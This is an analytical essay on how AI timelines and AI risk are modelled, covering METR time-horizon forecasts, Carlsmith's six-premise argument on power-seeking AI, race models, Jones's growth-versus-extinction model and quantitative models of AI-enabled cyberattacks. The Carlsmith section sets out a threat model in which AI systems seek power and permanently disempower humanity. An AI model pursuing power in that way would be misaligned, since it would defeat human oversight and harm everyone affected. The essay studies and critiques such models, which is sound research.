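METR's long-run rate was much too slow, and Jurkovic's full superexponential curve was far too fast because it overstated how much and how early AI would speed up research. The modellers reduced that effect in December 2025, but eleven months later METR's report on Anthropic suggested that they had reduced it too much.

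A curve on which each doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the last fits the measurements very well. It gives 30-fold growth in 20 months and a current doubling time of 3.5 months. But such a curve is easy to find once the measurements are known. A doubling time that held at 4.5 months and recently dropped to 3.6 would fit about as well, and that curve never reaches infinity. There are now a few more data points than titotal had, but they still do not determine the shape of the curve.

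Simpler methods did no worse. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, mainly by extending METR's trend and adding a little for its recent acceleration. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) decided this was much too low because a new system had already reached about 12 hours (METR's uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours). The 27 hours measured in November are close to her original forecast, although the harder tasks may partly explain the agreement.

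The story has a mixed record too. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the progress they could measure had run at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, which they later raised to about 75 per cent. Their early estimate of AI's contribution to research was only 17 per cent of the story's figure for that point. METR's report now puts that contribution above the story's figure.

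*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons in the AI 2027 story with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the story's horizons are more than 110 times too long. Most of this gap also appears in benchmark estimates, which are 33 to 41 times as long as the horizons Naam reports for real work. The story's horizons are about three times as long as the benchmark estimates. The gap between benchmarks and real work is a problem for any model that uses METR's tasks to estimate when research will be automated, including titotal's more cautious curves.

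### If the date turns out to be right

If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, people who called the date absurd will have been wrong, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues will deserve credit for taking it seriously early and in public. The April 2025 model will deserve much less credit. Its superexponential runs gave dates within a few years for almost any starting horizon, so they could be right about 2027 without being reliable. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had also abandoned the model's structure, moved their dates years later, and then returned to 2027 because of evidence that the first model did not use, about research at one company.

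An uneventful 2027 would not refute the claim that 2027 was a serious possibility either, because a forecast of 25 to 40 per cent is compatible with both outcomes. The quarterly updates offer a better test. Each one implies how much AI should be speeding up research a few months later, which METR or someone else can check long before anyone knows whether the final date was right. The model has had one such check so far, on the 1.7-fold speed-up, and did badly.

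## What purposes do models of AI risk serve?

METR could check one of the AI Futures Project's estimates within months, but nobody can check a model of catastrophic harm from AI this way, because no such catastrophe has happened. The people who build these risk models usually say the models are for something other than forecasting, though several also publish probabilities.

### Six premises and a product

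Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
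| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

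The probability that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith wrote that he mainly hoped to "facilitate productive debate", not to push for a specific number. The overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

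In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10 per cent, but he didn't say which premises he had changed his mind about. If he changed only one, it must have been the third or the fifth, because even certainty about any one of the others would leave the total below 8 per cent. He would have had to raise the third or the fifth from 40 to about 78 per cent.

Open Philanthropy also asked reviewers for their own probabilities, and their totals ranged from far below 0.1 per cent to more than 75 per cent. A reviewer whose total was above 75 per cent must have given every premise more than 75 per cent, and so disagreed with Carlsmith about at least four of the six. To get a total below 0.1 per cent, a reviewer must have given at least one premise less than 32 per cent, which is lower than any of Carlsmith's probabilities.

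People can also agree on the total for opposite reasons. Suppose two readers accept all of Carlsmith's numbers except those for the first and third premises. One reader puts these at 98 and 27 per cent, the other at 26 and 100 per cent, and both get a total of about 5 per cent. If they then learn that such systems will certainly exist by 2070, the first reader's total hardly changes, while the second's rises to about 20 per cent. So the breakdown seems more useful than the total. A later survey, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises so that readers can see which parts of his argument the evidence concerns.

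Breaking a risk into premises can also mislead, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so every extra premise tends to lower the product. Ten premises at 90 per cent each give only 35 per cent. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but this was not an independent check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He also pointed out that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so the product is a lower bound on the risk he was describing.

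Readers also cannot always change one number without reconsidering the others. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40 per cent partly because he thought fifty years was a long time to make progress on safety. Someone who now expects these systems by 2030 has to reconsider that premise as well as the first.

### Mapping a disagreement

In 2021, a group of researchers began publishing the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which tried to do something similar for the whole debate. They drew a network of questions, with arrows showing which answers affect which others. For example, whether AI progress will be sudden affects whether people will see small failures before large ones, which affects whether they will correct the problem in time. Two people who disagree about the risk could go through the network to find the first question they answer differently.

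It is hard to find a published dispute that anyone has used this map to narrow. One reason may be that using it takes a lot of work. Even twenty yes-or-no questions allow over a million combinations of answers, and most people who argue about AI risk have not thought about all twenty.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more direct method with 22 people. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best of these to close the gap by only about one percentage point, and neither group moved much towards the other during the study. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, over which the worried group gave a 40 per cent chance of severe harm from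 AI and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. The exercise was still useful because it showed that much of their dispute was about how soon the harm would come.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which classifies the points at which arguments about existential risk diverge, suggests why a single observation would settle so little. Matters of fact made up 39 per cent of the arguments' premises but only 19 per cent of the divergences. Claims about what causes what accounted for 37 per cent of the divergences, and forecasts for 25 per cent. A diagram of causes therefore addresses the most common kind of disagreement, though it can help only if people are willing to use it.

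### When knowing your rival makes things worse

A toy model leaves out most of these questions so that people can follow one mechanism completely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its level of care. If the winner's level of care is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

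Suppose there are two teams, and each thinks a victory for the other is as bad as a disaster. Their skills are random, with every level up to some maximum equally likely. If each team chooses the care that serves it best given what the other does, these are the chances of disaster:

| Maximum skill | Teams know neither skill | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
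| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In the middle row, if neither team knows how skilled it is, both take full care and each wins half the time. A team that cut its care to 0.9 would win about 55 per cent of the time, but its AI would be safe in only nine cases out of ten, so its chance of winning safely would fall from 50 to 49 per cent.

If both skills are public and one team leads by 0.1, a rival that takes no care will overtake it if it takes more than 0.1 of care. The leader therefore takes only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. A team that leads by 1 or more can take full care. The 42 per cent in the table is the average chance of disaster over all possible leads.

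Adding more teams also increases the chance of disaster. With three teams that know nothing about their skills and a maximum skill of 2, it rises from zero to 33 per cent.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that being careful always slows a team down, the winner takes everything, and each team chooses only once. The teams also can't make agreements, yet governments usually want information about their rivals mainly to check that everyone is complying with an agreement. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later modelled technology races and found that rivals have more reason to cut corners when they learn that they are close, and less when they learn that they are far apart.

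The original result therefore remains possible but is not a general rule. It is still useful to anyone who assumed that openness always calms a race, and they can check the mechanism by hand.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks what a society should do if it can choose its course. He weighs the growth that AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone. He wanted to show which economic forces matter, not to give an exact answer, which would depend on quantities nobody can measure precisely.

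In the simplest version, society can switch AI on for as long as it likes. While AI is on, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that humanity dies out. One more year is worth the risk as long as

v < g/δ = 0.10/0.01 = 10

where g is growth, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current level. Jones starts v at about 6. As people get richer v rises, because they have more to lose and need extra consumption less. Society should switch AI off when v reaches 10.

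How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. If it is 1 (economists call this log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The results are very different:

| Risk aversion | Years with AI on | Consumption at the end | Accepted chance of extinction |
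|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The result in the first row is the one that attracted attention. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that he found it surprising that such people would take "a one-in-three chance of killing everyone" for a 50-fold increase in consumption. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and even these people should never switch AI on.

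The contrast remains if AI makes consumption unlimited. With risk aversion of 1, well-being has no ceiling, so people should accept almost any risk of extinction for unlimited consumption. With risk aversion of 2 and Jones's starting point, unlimited consumption raises well-being only from 6 to 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it.

This result follows from the equations, so later work could hardly overturn it. We still don't know which row describes real people. Economists can study how people value a raise, but nobody has observed how they value 55 times as much of everything. Nobody has observed the damage from six degrees of warming either, so the formulas for it have the same problem.

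Jones also found that even cautious people should accept larger risks if AI lengthens their lives, because extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. If AI would double the time everyone alive has left, that gain alone would exactly offset a 50 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This calculation counts only people already alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations will think extinction much worse and accept far less risk.

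The blogger harsimony, who proposed some changes to the model, called it "a big if" whether society can make decisions about AI collectively. If it can't, the race model may be a better guide to what happens, even if everyone agrees on how much risk is acceptable.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

Neither toy model contains any data about AI systems. Since 2025, other researchers have tried to connect measurements of what these systems can do with estimates of the harm they might cause. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, describe this as combining two tasks: tracing how a hazard leads to harm, and estimating how likely and severe each path is.

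The most detailed attempt is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind,

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly harm is $10 million. If AI raises each of these four factors by a fifth, the harm roughly doubles, to $20.7 million.

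An attacker has to complete a series of steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and avoiding detection, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. If there are five steps and each succeeds half the time, about 3 per cent of attacks succeed. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 60 per cent, about 8 per cent of attacks succeed.

To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test problems, Cybench and BountyBench. They showed experts a problem and asked what value each factor would have if attackers had an AI system that could solve it. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, one of the nine scenarios, required about 50 estimates from each expert, so a language model simulating five different experts supplied the estimates for the other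 eight scenarios.

On the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When Murray and colleagues combined the factors, the increase in total harm based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the language model's.

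The AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two. The explanation in the language model's output was that AI tools might hinder very skilled attackers. That is possible, but part of the reduction came from how the model expressed uncertainty. Suppose nine in ten attacks cost $1 million and one in ten costs $100 million. The average is $10.9 million. If an estimator ignores the rare case and answers "between 1 and 3 million", the estimated average falls to about $2 million, even though nobody has claimed that attacks have become less harmful.

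Murray and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They write that the results "should not be interpreted as a forecast" and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They hope that specific figures will help experts pinpoint where they disagree, as Carlsmith hoped with his premises. But they also describe the approach as a way to forecast risk as AI improves, and say it could help companies decide whether to release a system and help governments set limits. Those uses require numbers that are at least roughly right. A company that quoted the figures when they were convenient but called them illustrative when challenged would be using them as a chameleon model.

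### Checking the numbers

Cyberattacks happen every day, so a model of them should be easier to test than Carlsmith's argument, but people rarely know what part AI played in an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that incident reports seldom allow confident attribution to AI, since an increase in attacks may have other causes. The harm without AI is also uncertain. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, take global losses from cybercrime to be about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A 10 per cent increase due to AI would be $50 billion if measured against the $500 billion figure, but less than $2 billion if measured against the FBI figure.

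In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summed up a workshop of 22 experts. It reports that the field has no record of outcomes to validate its models against, and suggests testing the parts instead. For example, researchers can give novices a hacking task, let a random half of them use an AI system, and compare the difference between the two groups' results with what the model assumed for that step. This is sensible, but it can't show whether the modellers left out an important kind of attack.

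They also warn that most current models treat their parameters as independent. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a new AI system is equally likely to be good or bad at hacking. If it is good, each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and if it is bad, 20 per cent. Averaging these to 50 per cent for each step and multiplying gives the attack a 12.5 per cent chance of success. But a system that is good at one step is probably good at all three, so the correct figure is 26 per cent. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by tying their estimates to benchmark scores and drawing all the estimates in a run from the same expert.

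### Does anyone decide anything with them?

AI companies have thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards, but most are based on what a system can do rather than how much harm to expect. A few contain numbers, though none of these required a model like Murray and colleagues'. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks, and that xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI once proposed a threshold of doubling attackers' productivity but later dropped it.

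Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which nobody can apply without estimating harm. Anterola and colleagues reused SaferAI's method to turn such wording into common limits for all companies. They call their cyber figures illustrative and say that the calculation doesn't determine whether a company should release a system. They found too little evidence to propose a limit for biological weapons, but that result is useful because it identifies which measurements are missing.

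Regulators have asked for risk models, but there is no public case so far of a regulator restricting an AI system, or a company withholding one, because of a number from such a model. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI systems calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, though Jackson and colleagues note that it doesn't define the term. The European Commission has also hired contractors, and its tender, as reproduced in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act*, covers workshops that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds to guide further testing. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it and SaferAI belong to the group that won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

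### Numbers that nobody can score

AI risk models have no track record of predictions, which is a good reason to use them to find disagreements and missing measurements. People can do this without knowing whether the overall risk estimate is right. Waiting for a track record would defeat the purpose, since the models are meant to help people avoid the events that would test the predictions.

Even a track record would do little to test an overall probability like Carlsmith's. Suppose one person gives catastrophe by 2070 a 5 per cent chance and another gives it 0.1 per cent. If 2070 arrives without a catastrophe, they will have given that outcome probabilities of 95 and 99.9 per cent, so the evidence would favour the second estimate by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1. Some of the premises are easier to test, because people will know long before 2070 whether systems of the kind Carlsmith described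 exist and whether any has done a trillion dollars of damage.

Carlsmith's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070 is a forecast, regardless of how he hoped people would use it. He thought a rough number was better than a phrase such as "significant risk", which one reader may take to mean 1 per cent and another 30. That is a fair reason to give a number, provided that people who quote it also quote the range of 1 to 40 per cent.

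The greater danger is using a number for a decision it can't support. Jackson and colleagues note that many current models may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound may be enough for choosing which weakness to fix first, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs an upper bound. A regulator that mistook a lower bound for an upper bound would approve systems that should be stopped.
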